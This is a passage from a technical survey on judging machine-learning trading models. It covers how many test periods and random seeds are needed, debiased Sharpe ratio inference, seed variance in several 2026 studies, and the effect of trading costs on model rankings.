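Now train each method with K seeds, test every run in the same P independent periods and average the results. The shared period effect is the same for both methods, so it cancels in the difference. For each method, the average contains P method-by-period effects, K seed effects and KP seed-by-period effects, and averaging divides each variance by the number of effects. The two methods' effects are independent, which doubles the total:

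variance of the difference = 2[σ²mp/P + σ²s/K + σ²sp/(KP)].

This example uses invented standard deviations of 0.4 for the method-by-period effect, 0.2 for the seed effect and 0.3 for the seed-by-period effect. With three seeds and one period, the variance is 2 × (0.16 + 0.013 + 0.03) = 0.407, and the standard error is 0.64. The table gives the standard error for other combinations.

| Seeds per method | 1 period | 4 periods | 16 periods |
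|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

With a single period, going from 3 seeds to 100 lowers the standard error only from 0.64 to 0.57, because extra seeds don't average out the method-by-period effect. Testing the original 3 seeds in 3 more periods lowers it to 0.35.

Error bars based only on seeds can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about other dates. With 100 seeds and one period, the spread between runs gives a standard error of √[2 × (0.04 + 0.09) / 100] = 0.05 for the difference. A gap of 0.3 would then be about six standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence that method A does better on these dates. The same gap is weak evidence that A does better on other dates too, because the standard error for that claim is 0.57.

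These figures fit the earlier formulas if each period is one year. A Sharpe ratio measured over a year has a variance of about 1, and the method-by-period and seed-by-period effects account for 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 of it. This implies a correlation of 0.75 between the daily returns of one run of A and one run of B. The remaining 0.75 of the variance is the shared period effect, which doesn't cancel if a researcher compares a new model's ratio with one from a paper that used other dates. With three seeds and one year each, the standard error of such a comparison is 1.38, compared with 0.64 when both models are tested on the same dates.

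*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) shows how the test period can shift the Sharpe ratios of most models together. It compares 11 versions of a stock-ranking model, with and without a quantum circuit as one layer, over test blocks of 125 days. In a block that covered the market recovery of 2020, 51 of the 55 runs had a negative Sharpe ratio. In the next block, 52 of the 55 were positive. Sampling error could explain swings of this kind, because a ratio measured over 125 days has a standard error of 1.4 and the models trade the same stocks. Within a block, the spread between seeds was at least as large as the differences between versions.

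The model comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to separate the sources of error in test scores. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies it to AI agents that navigate simulated mazes, with maps in place of periods. If every agent is tested on the same maps, the difficulty of those maps cancels when the agents are compared.

### How many independent periods a test contains

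The formula assumes that the P periods are independent, and blocks from a walk-forward test usually aren't. When a training set that covers 1990 to 2010 grows by one year, about 95% of the new set is old data. If a model has learned a false pattern from the 1990s, later models will probably learn it too and lose money on it in block after block. Market conditions can also last longer than a block. If large companies do well for five years, a method that tends to favour them will look good in five yearly tests.

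If the method-by-period effects of any two blocks have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

σ²mp × [1 + (P − 1)r] / P

so P blocks are worth only P / [1 + (P − 1)r] independent ones. With r = 0.2, four blocks count as 2.5 and ten count as 3.6, and no number of blocks can count as more than five. In the example with three seeds and four periods, allowing for this correlation in the method-by-period effect raises the standard error from 0.35 to 0.41.

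Testing on several markets over the same dates has the same weakness. Shares in different countries often rise and fall together, and a method that suits one market in a given year is likely to suit others. If the correlation between markets is 0.5, ten markets in one year count as 1.8 independent periods.

Cutting a record into shorter blocks adds no information. Splitting four years into sixteen quarters gives four times as many Sharpe ratios as splitting them into years, but each ratio has about four times the variance.

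Averaging over repeated random splits of one dataset has a similar limit. Eve and colleagues use the same variance formula and point out that the variance of the average can't fall below the covariance between splits, however many splits there are. *Beyond Differences* (2026) applies a standard correction to this variance, which replaces 1/J, where J is the number of splits, with 1/J plus the ratio of test data to training data. With 30 splits and a ratio of 0.25, the corrected variance is 8.5 times as large, so the 30 splits are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

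Even so, Eve and colleagues found that repeated splitting was worth the effort. In one of their experiments on real data, 20 splits gave the precision of a test set about 11 times as large. Forecasters can't copy this method directly, because a random split of dates would let the model train on data from after the dates it is tested on.

### What the features are worth

A paper may also claim that its features, such as company accounts and interest rates, contain valuable information about future returns. A model's test result is only indirect evidence of this, because the model may have learned the relationship badly. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that measured accuracy systematically understates how predictable returns are, because no method can recover the whole relationship from limited data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar point about a competition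 to predict people's life outcomes, where all the models scored poorly. Better data might still make some of those outcomes predictable.

Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, give this claim an exact meaning. Their target is the Sharpe ratio that a given trading rule would earn if its forecasts were the true expected returns given the features. Each combination of features and trading rule has only one such ratio, so a linear regression and a neural network are two ways to estimate the same number. This target can't be used to rank models because the true difference between them is zero by definition.

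An ordinary confidence interval allows for luck in the test returns but treats the forecasts as exact. That is reasonable for a claim about trained models. For Barendse and Cheng's target, the interval is valid only if the forecast error is small compared with the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T months. A neural network's forecast error may shrink more slowly, so a longer history doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

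Adding stocks may not solve it either. A dataset of 3,000 stocks over 360 months has more than a million rows, but it contains only 360 values of an interest rate or of market volatility. If the model's estimate of the effect of interest rates is wrong, the same error applies to every stock and doesn't average out. Features of individual companies are also correlated across stocks. For company size, Barendse and Cheng found a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, in 62% of the pairs of stocks they examined.

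One of their worked cases shows that even a small error can matter. A linear regression misses a slight curve in the effect of a common feature. Suppose the missing part has only 5% of the standard deviation of the other expected returns, the common feature accounts for half the variance of those returns, and the test lasts 400 months. By their formula, a market-timing rule's monthly ratio comes out 0.061 too high on average, with a standard error of 0.043, so the ordinary 95% interval would miss the true ratio about 29% of the time.

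The ratio is too high in this case. Common trading rules don't maximise the Sharpe ratio even with perfect forecasts, so an error can happen to raise it. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) finds the opposite for its linear models, where errors in the estimated coefficients add volatility and lower the ratio.

### How the correction works

A Sharpe ratio depends on the average return and the average squared return. Barendse and Cheng estimate how far forecast errors have shifted each average and subtract that amount. Their approach is a form of debiased machine learning.

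The simplest case is a rule whose position in a share index equals the forecast f. If the index then returns r, the portfolio earns f × r. The corrected calculation uses

f × r − f × (f − r)

where f − r is the amount by which the forecast missed. Let the true expected return be m and the forecast be m + e. The ordinary average is m² + me, so an error in the forecast changes it in direct proportion. The corrected average is m² − e², which changes only with the square of the error. If m is 1 and the forecast is 1.2, the true value is 1, the ordinary average is 1.2 and the corrected average is 0.96.

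The correction for squared returns works similarly but also needs an estimate of how the stocks' returns vary together. Researchers don't have to retrain any models, but they must train each one only on dates before its test dates. The forecasts must still be fairly accurate, because the e² remains. In the worked case with the missing curve, the correction reduces the error in the monthly ratio from 0.061 to 0.026, and the interval misses the true ratio about 9% of the time.

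The correction depends on how much each position changes when a forecast changes slightly, but a stock's weight in a decile portfolio jumps as soon as it enters the top tenth. Barendse and Cheng therefore replace the jump with a smooth curve. Heavier smoothing makes the correction more stable but moves the portfolio further from the original decile rule.

### Coverage in simulations

Barendse and Cheng tested the method on simulated markets where they knew the true ratio. They trained a small neural network on 25 features over 420 dates and tested it on the next 360. The table shows how often, in 1,000 simulations, a 95% interval contained the true ratio when a common feature accounted for about 40% of the variation in expected returns.

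| Portfolio and interval | 50 stocks | 150 stocks | 250 stocks | 500 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market timing, ordinary | 89.5% | 75.1% | 64.7% | 58.0% |
| Market timing, corrected | 94.7% | 95.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Long-short with heavier smoothing, ordinary | 80.5% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 85.6% |
| Long-short with heavier smoothing, corrected | 89.4% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Long-short with lightest smoothing, ordinary | 91.0% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
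| Long-short with lightest smoothing, corrected | 85.0% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% |

For market timing, the ordinary interval gets worse as the number of stocks grows, and the correction fixes this. For long-short portfolios, the results depend on the smoothing. In the version closest to a real decile rule, the ordinary interval was more reliable than the corrected one.

The simulation probably exaggerates the problem for market timing. Its stocks have independent random shocks, which nearly cancel in an index of 500 stocks, so about 91% of the variation in the index's return is predictable. Campbell and Thompson showed that predicting 1% of the variation in monthly returns would be very valuable in the real stock market. The worked case with the missing curve also has independent shocks.

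### Results for 1987 to 2021

Barendse and Cheng then applied the correction to US stocks over the 420 months from January 1987 to December 2021. They followed a 2020 study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, which used 94 company characteristics, eight economic indicators and each company's industry. They retrained nine forecasting methods every year. Each neural-network forecast was the average of the forecasts from three trained networks, which reduces the effect of the random seed.

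The table gives annual Sharpe ratios and, in brackets, t-statistics for the test against zero. The long-short portfolios are lightly smoothed decile portfolios, and the market-timing portfolios vary their position in the S&P 500 with its forecast return. All returns are before trading costs.

| Method | Long-short, ordinary | Long-short, corrected | Timing, ordinary | Timing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
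| Regression on three characteristics | 0.79 (4.0) | 0.76 (4.0) | 0.46 (2.6) | 0.44 (3.6) |
| Elastic net | 1.69 (7.8) | 1.70 (8.8) | 0.53 (2.8) | 0.55 (2.9) |
| Principal components | 1.62 (7.0) | 1.60 (7.6) | 0.51 (3.2) | 0.55 (3.7) |
| Partial least squares | 1.88 (7.4) | 1.82 (8.4) | 0.47 (2.7) | 0.48 (3.2) |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 2.20 (9.9) | 2.17 (11.0) | 0.61 (2.8) | 0.67 (3.2) |
| Network, 2 hidden layers | 1.47 (5.6) | 1.94 (6.6) | 0.49 (2.5) | 0.49 (1.8) |
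| Network, 3 hidden layers | 0.95 (4.5) | 0.94 (5.2) | 0.59 (3.1) | 0.59 (2.4) |
| Network, 4 hidden layers | 0.11 (0.6) | 0.34 (0.4) | 0.51 (2.6) | 0.50 (1.8) |
| Network, 5 hidden layers | −0.01 (0.0) | −0.08 (−0.2) | 0.52 (2.6) | 0.51 (1.8) |

The evidence for the long-short portfolios is strong. Seven of their nine Sharpe ratios are significantly above zero with either calculation. Five of those portfolios also significantly beat all three passive benchmarks, whose ratios were between 0.52 and 0.61. The ratio for the network with one hidden layer was higher than the S&P 500's by 1.59 before the correction and 1.56 after it, more than five standard errors in both cases.

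Market timing did much worse. All nine ratios were significantly above zero by the ordinary test, but only six were after the correction. The three that lost significance hardly changed in size. For the network with two hidden layers, the ratio stayed at 0.49 while its standard error rose from 0.20 to 0.27. A ratio above zero is also a low standard for a strategy that mostly holds shares during a long rise in the market. No timing portfolio significantly beat any of the passive benchmarks, with or without the correction.

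The correction can also weaken evidence against a model. The timing portfolio of the network with four hidden layers had a Sharpe ratio 0.10 below that of the S&P 500, which was a significant difference by the ordinary test. The correction widened the gap to 0.11 but raised its standard error from 0.045 to 0.103, so the gap was no longer significant.

The long-short results also show where the method fails. Apart from the three-characteristic regression, all the methods use the same features and trading rule, so their corrected ratios estimate the same number. Yet the corrected 95% interval is 1.8 to 2.6 for the network with one hidden layer and 0.6 to 1.3 for the network with three. These intervals don't overlap, so at least one network's forecasts were probably too inaccurate for the correction to work. The estimate from the network with one hidden layer is more credible, because its forecasts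 of individual stocks had the highest out-of-sample R², 0.33% compared with 0.16%. For the network with four hidden layers, lighter smoothing produced a negative estimate of the portfolio's variance, which left its Sharpe ratio undefined.

### The ratio an investor can earn

Investors don't know the true expected returns, so they need a strategy that works well despite errors in their estimates. Lassance (2026), in *Maximizing the Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratio*, derives formulas for the average and variance of a portfolio's Sharpe ratio on new data when its weights depend on estimated average returns and covariances. Investors can use these formulas to choose weights that maximise the expected ratio after accounting for estimation errors, or weights that give a slightly lower expected ratio with less variance.

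In tests on several datasets, an equal mix of four such strategies had an average annual Sharpe ratio of 0.89 before trading costs and 0.85 after them. A minimum-variance portfolio, which doesn't need forecasts of average returns, had ratios of 0.76 and 0.73.

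## What a few random seeds can show

A single run can't show how well a training method usually does. The three to five seeds that papers typically use are often enough to reveal an unstable method, but rarely enough to show that one method's Sharpe ratio is 0.2 or 0.3 higher than another's.

The problem was known in other fields before it appeared in finance. As *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* recounts, Henderson and colleagues documented it for reinforcement learning in 2018. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues showed that seeds could affect results on standard machine-learning benchmarks more than the choice of algorithm did. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeats one language-model training recipe with different seeds and finds that the variation between runs is about twice the error bar that papers usually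 quote, which ignores this variation.

### How well a few runs measure the spread

Let K be the number of runs and s the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true seed spread runs from

s × √[(K − 1) / u] to s × √[(K − 1) / l]

where l and u cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of K − 1 squared standard normal variables. For three runs, l is 0.051 and u is 7.38, so the interval runs from 0.52s to 6.3s. A measured spread of 0.1 is therefore compatible with a true spread anywhere between 0.05 and 0.63.

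Small samples also tend to make a method look more stable than it is. With three runs, the measured spread is below the true spread 63% of the time and less than half the true spread 22% of the time. With five runs, it is less than half the true spread only 9% of the time.

To compare two methods with K runs each, researchers usually divide the difference in mean Sharpe ratio by s × √(2/K), where s is the spread across runs, and treat the result as a t-statistic with 2K − 2 degrees of freedom. With a spread of 0.3 and three runs each, the standard error of the difference is 0.245. Because a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom has fat tails, the difference must exceed 2.78 standard errors, or 0.68, to be significant at the 5% level, rather than the usual 1.96 standard errors. The last two columns of the table assume a spread of 0.3 for both methods.

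| Runs per method | True spread as a multiple of the measured one (95% interval) | Measured gap needed for significance | True gap that the test finds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Some researchers avoid assuming normality by comparing ranks. With three runs per method, a two-sided rank test can't reach significance at the 5% level. Even if every run of method A beats every run of method B, the p-value is 0.10, because six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits are that extreme. With five runs per method, the lowest possible p-value is 0.008.

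All these figures leave out the uncertainty about other dates, which the previous section covered.

### What the ± sign means

Suppose a table gives Sharpe ratios of 1.5 ± 0.3 for method A and 1.0 ± 0.3 for method B, over five seeds each. If 0.3 is the standard deviation between runs, the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.19 and a p-value of 0.03. If 0.3 is the standard error of each mean, the difference has a standard error of 0.42 and a p-value of 0.27. Under a third convention, 0.3 is half the width of a 95% confidence interval for each mean, and the p-value is 0.01.

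The standard deviation measures how far a single run typically lies from the average, so a firm that plans to train one model and trade with it needs this figure. It stays about the same however many runs there are. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average, which a researcher needs when comparing the averages of two methods. It equals the standard deviation divided by √K, where K is the number of runs, so it shrinks with more runs.

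Readers can answer the question themselves if the paper lists the ratio for each seed, but not if it gives only "mean ± error over five seeds" in a caption.

### Averaging the ratios or averaging the returns

Researchers usually summarise K runs in one Sharpe ratio in one of two ways, which give different values. They can calculate each run's ratio and average the K ratios. Or they can average the runs' returns on each day, as if an investor had divided the capital equally among the K models, and calculate one ratio from those daily averages.

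The second figure is higher because the runs' errors partly cancel. If each run has an average return of μ and a volatility of σ, and any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the combined portfolio also earns μ, but its variance is

σ² × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

Its Sharpe ratio is therefore the ratio of a single run multiplied by

√(K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]).

Suppose three runs each have a volatility of 10% a year and earn 9%, 12% and 15% above cash. Their Sharpe ratios are 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.2. If the correlation between any two runs is 0.6, a portfolio split equally among them earns 12% above cash with a volatility of 10% × √(2.2/3) = 8.6%, so its Sharpe ratio is 1.40. A paper that compared this 1.40 with a competitor's average of 1.25 across runs would appear to show an improvement of 0.15, even though the new method's own average is 0.05 lower than the competitor's.

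Even when researchers treat both methods alike, the choice between averaging the runs' ratios and combining their returns can reverse the ranking. Suppose method A's five runs have an average ratio of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.9 between their returns, while method B's have an average ratio of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.4. Combining the returns raises A's ratio to 1.04 and B's to 1.25. B is worse for an investor who trains one model, but better for one who trains five and spreads the money among them. Both methods also need the same number of runs, since B's combined ratio would be 1.16 with three runs and 1.33 with ten.

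Researchers can also combine runs by averaging their forecasts, as Barendse and Cheng did. If positions are proportional to forecasts, trading on the average forecast gives the same Sharpe ratio as averaging the runs' returns. With a decile rule it generally doesn't, because the average forecast may put different stocks in the top tenth than the individual runs do.

### One hundred agents on the same stocks

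Few studies have enough runs to show the whole distribution. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained 100 trading agents that differed only in their seeds. They used PPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a model acts in a simulation and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Each day, every agent used 20 days of data to score 103 Taiwanese stocks and held the 15 with the largest weights.

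Lin and colleagues trained each agent on data from 2016 to 2021, used the next three years to choose which saved version to keep, and tested that version on 345 days from January 2025 to July 2026. Buying equal amounts of all 103 stocks on the first day and holding them returned 240.1%. Only 29 of the 100 agents did better after trading costs, and the median agent returned 189.7%. These returns are too high in absolute terms, because the list contains only companies that survived the whole period.

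The study reports these agents' returns, not their Sharpe ratios. Compounding exaggerates differences in total return, so the Sharpe ratios would probably vary less.

For comparison, Lin and colleagues drew 200 random portfolios of 15 stocks that traded about as much as the agents. The random portfolios had a median return of 189.1%, and their returns covered much the same range as the agents' returns. Most of the differences between seeds could therefore be like the differences between stocks picked at random.

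A team that trained only three of these agents would have had a 20% chance of seeing at least two beat buy-and-hold, and it might then have reported that most of its runs succeeded. Two of the 100 agents earned 1,128% and 2,222%. A team with three runs would have had a 94% chance of seeing neither, and its measured spread would then have been far too small. The intervals in the table above assume a normal distribution, so they would be too narrow for results like these.

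Lin and colleagues also found that five runs per setting could mislead them while tuning. They changed one setting at a time and compared average excess returns over the three validation years. The best change, a higher learning rate, beat the original setting by 13.4 percentage points. They then ran the original setting five more times as a control, and these runs beat the first five by 8.2 points.

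With 100 runs of each setting, the higher learning rate did perform better on the validation years, with a median excess return of 13.3% compared with 6.0% for the original setting. But on the test dates, 35 of its runs beat buy-and-hold, compared with 29 for the original, and this difference was not significant (p = 0.36).

### Different results from the same seed

Repeating a run with the same seed should give the same model. When Lin and colleagues repeated a run five times with the same seed and type of hardware, the excess return in the test ranged from −83.1 to +306.7 percentage points. They describe this span as 70% of the range of all 100 agents, but that calculation can't include the two extreme runs, so they may mean that 70% of the agents fell within this span.

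The seed fixed every random choice in the program, and two runs with the same seed started from identical weights, but it did not fix the order in which the graphics processor added numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the last digit of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Lin and colleagues suggest how such a tiny difference could grow, although they have not measured it. The agent holds only the top 15 stocks, so a change in the last digit of a score can replace one stock with another. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own trades also produce the data for its next update. A different trade therefore changes the training data, which slightly changes the agent, and this can repeat over 1,200 rounds of training.

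Programmers can force a fixed order of arithmetic, which makes runs repeatable but slower. This helps other researchers check a result, but it doesn't make the result more typical, because a repeatable run is still a single draw from the distribution. Results still vary as much between seeds as before.

Even nearly identical agents can have very different returns. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues compared 14 pairs of runs that shared their initial weights. On an average day, the two portfolios in a pair had 13.67 of their 15 stocks in common, but the returns in one pair differed by 311 percentage points. With so few holdings, one or two stocks that rise several-fold can account for most of a portfolio's return.

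### Why more seeds don't replace more days

Using many seeds can make weak evidence look very strong. Lin and colleagues calculated the information coefficient of each agent's weights on each day. The coefficient averaged only 0.0043, but 66 of the 100 agents had a positive average. Testing the 100 averages against zero gave p = 0.00018.

Lin and colleagues reject this p-value because all the agents traded on the same days. If the stocks the agents tended to favour happened to do well during those 345 days, many agents would have positive coefficients together. They point out that the effective sample size is closer to the number of days than to the number of seeds.

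By a rough calculation, one day's coefficient across 103 stocks has a standard deviation of about 0.10 from chance alone, so an agent's average over 345 days has a standard error of about 0.0054. If the agents' errors were independent, averaging 100 agents would lower the standard error to 0.0005, and an average of 0.0043 would be very strong evidence of skill. If each pair of agents' errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls only to 0.0038, and the same average is just 1.1 standard errors above zero.

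The test does support the narrower claim that another agent trained in the same way would probably have a positive coefficient on these days. To test for skill on other days, researchers could average the 100 coefficients for each day and treat the 345 daily averages as the sample, allowing for correlation between nearby days. *QuantCortex* instead resamples dates within each seed's record.

The same caution applies to the count of 29 winners. Lin and colleagues also tested each agent, as it stood at the end of training, in four periods. Of the 100 agents, 42 beat buy-and-hold in 2022, 21 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 18 in the main test. Chance differences between seeds would typically change such a count by four or five.

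### A headline from one seed

The main result often comes from a single seed. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes Agora, a system in which language-model agents search for formulas that predict stock returns and for better ways to score those formulas. Agora had a Sharpe ratio of 1.87 on the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies, over 91 trading days in 2026. This was the result of one run, which took about 60 hours and 4,500 calls to a language model, and the budget did not allow a second.

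The strongest competitor, AlphaGen-PPO, uses reinforcement learning to search for formulas. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.33 with seed 42 and −3.06 with seed 0. Li and colleagues give a mean of −0.755 and a standard deviation of 2.2 over three seeds, which implies a ratio of about −0.54 for the third seed.

They consider the gap of 2.6 between Agora and this mean stronger evidence than their paired test on daily returns, which gave a one-sided p-value of 0.42 against the seed-42 run. They also describe the gap as more than ten times the noise, but it is only 1.2 times the standard deviation between AlphaGen-PPO's seeds. If Agora's ratio varies as much from run to run, the difference between one Agora run and the mean of three AlphaGen-PPO runs has a standard error of 2.5. The gap is then about one standard error, with a p-value of around 0.4.

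The three runs show that AlphaGen-PPO is unstable on this test. The lower limit for the true spread of its ratio across seeds is 0.52 × 2.2 = 1.1, so the ratio from seed 42 alone is weak evidence about the method. Its average ratio is still almost unknown, since the 95% interval runs from −6.2 to 4.7.

Small changes to a system are even harder to judge from single runs. Li and colleagues tested a version of Agora that could not add new scoring methods. When they gave it two scoring methods that the full system had discovered, its Sharpe ratio rose from −0.38 to 0.02, and they treat the increase of 0.40 as the value of knowing those methods in advance. But their results for two seeds imply that rerunning the original restricted version with another seed raised its ratio from −0.38 to 0.42, which is twice the increase with no change to the system.

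Adding seeds can also change which method ranks first. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) compares reinforcement-learning agents that trade SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In a single run, the proposed agent had the highest return and Sharpe ratio. Over five seeds, it still had the highest average return, but an agent trained with another algorithm had a higher average Sharpe ratio.

### Three seeds that nearly agree

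Other papers report almost no variation between seeds. In *F²Agent*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that combines prices, technical indicators, news and market sentiment to decide each day whether to hold an asset or cash. They ran it with three seeds on Apple shares and bitcoin, from April to September 2025. The table shows the Sharpe ratio for each seed, beside those of a Transformer (a standard neural network) and a version of F²Agent that combines its inputs in a simpler way.

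| Model | Asset | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F²Agent | Apple | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.21 ± 0.01 |
| Transformer | Apple | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.68 ± 0.13 |
| Simpler combination | Apple | 0.33 | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.15 ± 0.43 |
| F²Agent | Bitcoin | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 1.50 ± 0.09 |
| Transformer | Bitcoin | 1.18 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 1.05 ± 0.13 |
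| Simpler combination | Bitcoin | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.41 ± 0.18 |

For F²Agent on Apple shares, the upper limit for the true spread is only about 0.06. Its spread is also significantly smaller than those of the other two models in a standard F-test. On bitcoin, the differences in spread are not significant.

The three Sharpe ratios for Apple agree partly by coincidence. The runs had annual returns of 50.1%, 47.6% and 55.6%, so they can't have made the same trades. The run with the highest return also had the highest volatility, which kept its Sharpe ratio close to the others.

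F²Agent's ratio varied little between seeds, but it fell when Liu and colleagues later extended the test to March 2026 without changing the training data. It dropped from 1.22 to 1.02 on Apple shares and from 1.52 to 0.84 on bitcoin. The drop on Apple is about 20 times the standard deviation between seeds.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether F²Agent had a higher annual return than the Transformer on Apple shares. They paired the runs by seed number and found an average advantage of 19.9 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.015. But the same seed produces unrelated initial weights in two different networks, so there is little reason to pair runs that share one. Three runs of each model can be paired in six ways, which give p-values from 0.015 to 0.10, and pairing by seed number happens to give the lowest. Liu and colleagues present the tests only as supporting evidence because they had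 so few seeds.

### Why the studies disagree

The strongest claim that seeds hardly matter comes from *A Controlled Comparison*, which attributes at most 0.04% of the variation in forecast error to the seed and concludes that three seeds are enough. It compares nine forecasting architectures on 12 assets at two horizons. Its 918 experiments consist of 270 tuning runs and 648 final runs, with three seeds for each combination of architecture, asset and horizon.

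That percentage is probably too low. The calculation treats the seed as a factor shared by all models, so it mainly measures whether one seed, such as 123, was better on average than another, such as 456. Most of the scatter between one model's runs goes into the residual. The results for individual assets are more informative, because at a single horizon only the architecture and the seed vary. For four-hour forecasts, the architecture explained 99.75% of the variation for bitcoin and 97.44% for the euro–dollar exchange rate. The seeds must account for the remaining 0.25% and 2.56%.

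Even these shares are small, but they describe forecast errors, not profits. On average, the models predicted the direction of price changes correctly 50.08% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Suppose hourly returns are equally likely to be +0.5% or −0.5%, and one run always forecasts +0.01% while another, with a different seed, always forecasts −0.01%. Their average squared errors are identical, but the first run buys every hour and the second sells, so their Sharpe ratios before costs have opposite signs. Comparing forecast errors would therefore show no effect of the seed, even though its effect on trading results is very large.

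The training method may also matter. The most unstable results above come from reinforcement learning, where an early difference changes the data that the model learns from later. In supervised training, the model learns from fixed examples with known answers. Lin and colleagues trained their network this way too, to imitate a simple rule that buys the stocks with the highest recent returns. This time 25 of 32 runs beat buy-and-hold, but their Sharpe ratios still ranged from 1.22 to 3.31. Supervised training improved the typical result, but a single run was still unreliable. The comparison favours imitation, because Lin and colleagues already knew the rule had worked on these test dates.

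F²Agent has fewer ways to differ from one run to the next. Pretrained language models process its news and sentiment data, so much of the system does not start from random weights. It also makes only one decision a day, whether to hold a single asset, and two runs that agree on most days will have similar returns. This can't be the whole explanation, since the simpler version makes the same kind of decision and its Sharpe ratio on Apple shares ranged from −0.34 to 0.45.

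The length of the test matters for all of these systems. Suppose every run of a method has the same true Sharpe ratio, and any two runs' returns have a correlation of ρ. Over T years, luck in the market alone will produce a typical spread between runs of

√[(1 − ρ) / T].

Over 91 days, this is 1.7 if the runs' returns are uncorrelated and 1.2 if the correlation is 0.5. The spread of 2.2 for AlphaGen-PPO is compatible with either figure, because three runs give only a poor estimate of the spread. Its three seeds may have produced equally good models that happened to hold different stocks in a short test. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* used blocks of 125 days and reports a gap of up to 4.39 between the best and worst seeds of one model. The same effect may explain part of that gap.

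Over ten years, the spread from luck falls to 0.22 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.10 with a correlation of 0.9. If ten or more runs still differ by much more than that, some of the trained models are probably better than others.

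## Whether leaving out trading costs is a fair comparison

Longer tests and more seeds reduce the effect of luck on a comparison, but they don't correct for trading costs that the simulation leaves out. About half of the trading tests in Henry Zhang's audit left them out. Whether the comparison is still fair depends mainly on how much each model trades.

### The case for zero costs

A gross Sharpe ratio separates the quality of the forecasts from the cost of trading on them. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues set costs to zero in training and in their main evaluation for this reason. They argue that any fixed cost assumption could badly distort the comparison, because some of their futures are very cheap to trade and others, such as lumber, are not.

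Costs also depend on the trader. A large fund pushes up the price it pays when it buys, and a skilled trading desk pays less than a careless one. A gross result lets each reader deduct their own costs. Rahimikia and colleagues describe their gross portfolios as an "economic horse race" that compares forecasts under the same conditions, and they don't present the ratios as profits anyone could have earned.

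Deducting costs only after training may also understate what an architecture could achieve, because a model trained to maximise gross returns is not penalised for trading often. *Taming the Greeks* (2026), a study of option portfolios, tested this by including costs in the training objective of an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network. The best model before costs had a Sharpe ratio of 2.339 and still led at a cost of 50 basis points, with 1.574. At 100 basis points, the LSTM trained with costs overtook it, by 0.871 to 0.860.

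### The net Sharpe ratio

The reply to these arguments is that ignoring costs treats models equally only if they trade equally. Let μ be a strategy's average gross excess return per year and σ its volatility. Let V be the value it trades per year as a multiple of capital, counting both purchases and sales, and c the cost per unit traded. Costs vary little from day to day compared with returns, so they hardly change the volatility, and

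net Sharpe ratio = (μ − cV) / σ = gross Sharpe ratio − c × (V / σ).

Suppose models A and B both have an annual volatility of 10%, with Sharpe ratios of 1.0 and 1.1 before trading costs. Model A trades 20% of its capital a day and model B trades 30%. If trading costs 5 basis points of the amount traded, the annual cost is 0.20 × 252 × 0.05% = 2.52% for A and 3.78% for B. Their Sharpe ratios after costs are (10 − 2.52) / 10 = 0.75 and (11 − 3.78) / 10 = 0.72, so the ranking reverses.

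The ranking of the two models reverses when B's extra trading costs exceed its extra gross return. Each year, B earns one percentage point more than A before costs and trades an extra 25.2 times its capital, so the two break even at a trading cost of 1% / 25.2, or about 4 basis points. A trader who pays 2 basis points should prefer B, and one who pays 6 should prefer A.

The formula divides trading by volatility, so equal turnover alone does not quite make a comparison fair. The table shows how flat costs affected four of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on US stocks, with turnover given as a daily average share of capital.

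| Model | Turnover | Volatility | No cost | 10 bp | 20 bp | 30 bp | 50 bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 72% | 11.1% | 3.88 | 2.23 | 0.60 | −1.04 | −4.30 |
| Ordinary regression | 118% | 12.4% | 2.48 | 0.08 | −2.32 | −4.72 | −9.49 |
| LSTM | 17% | 22.2% | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Transformer | 10% | 21.7% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

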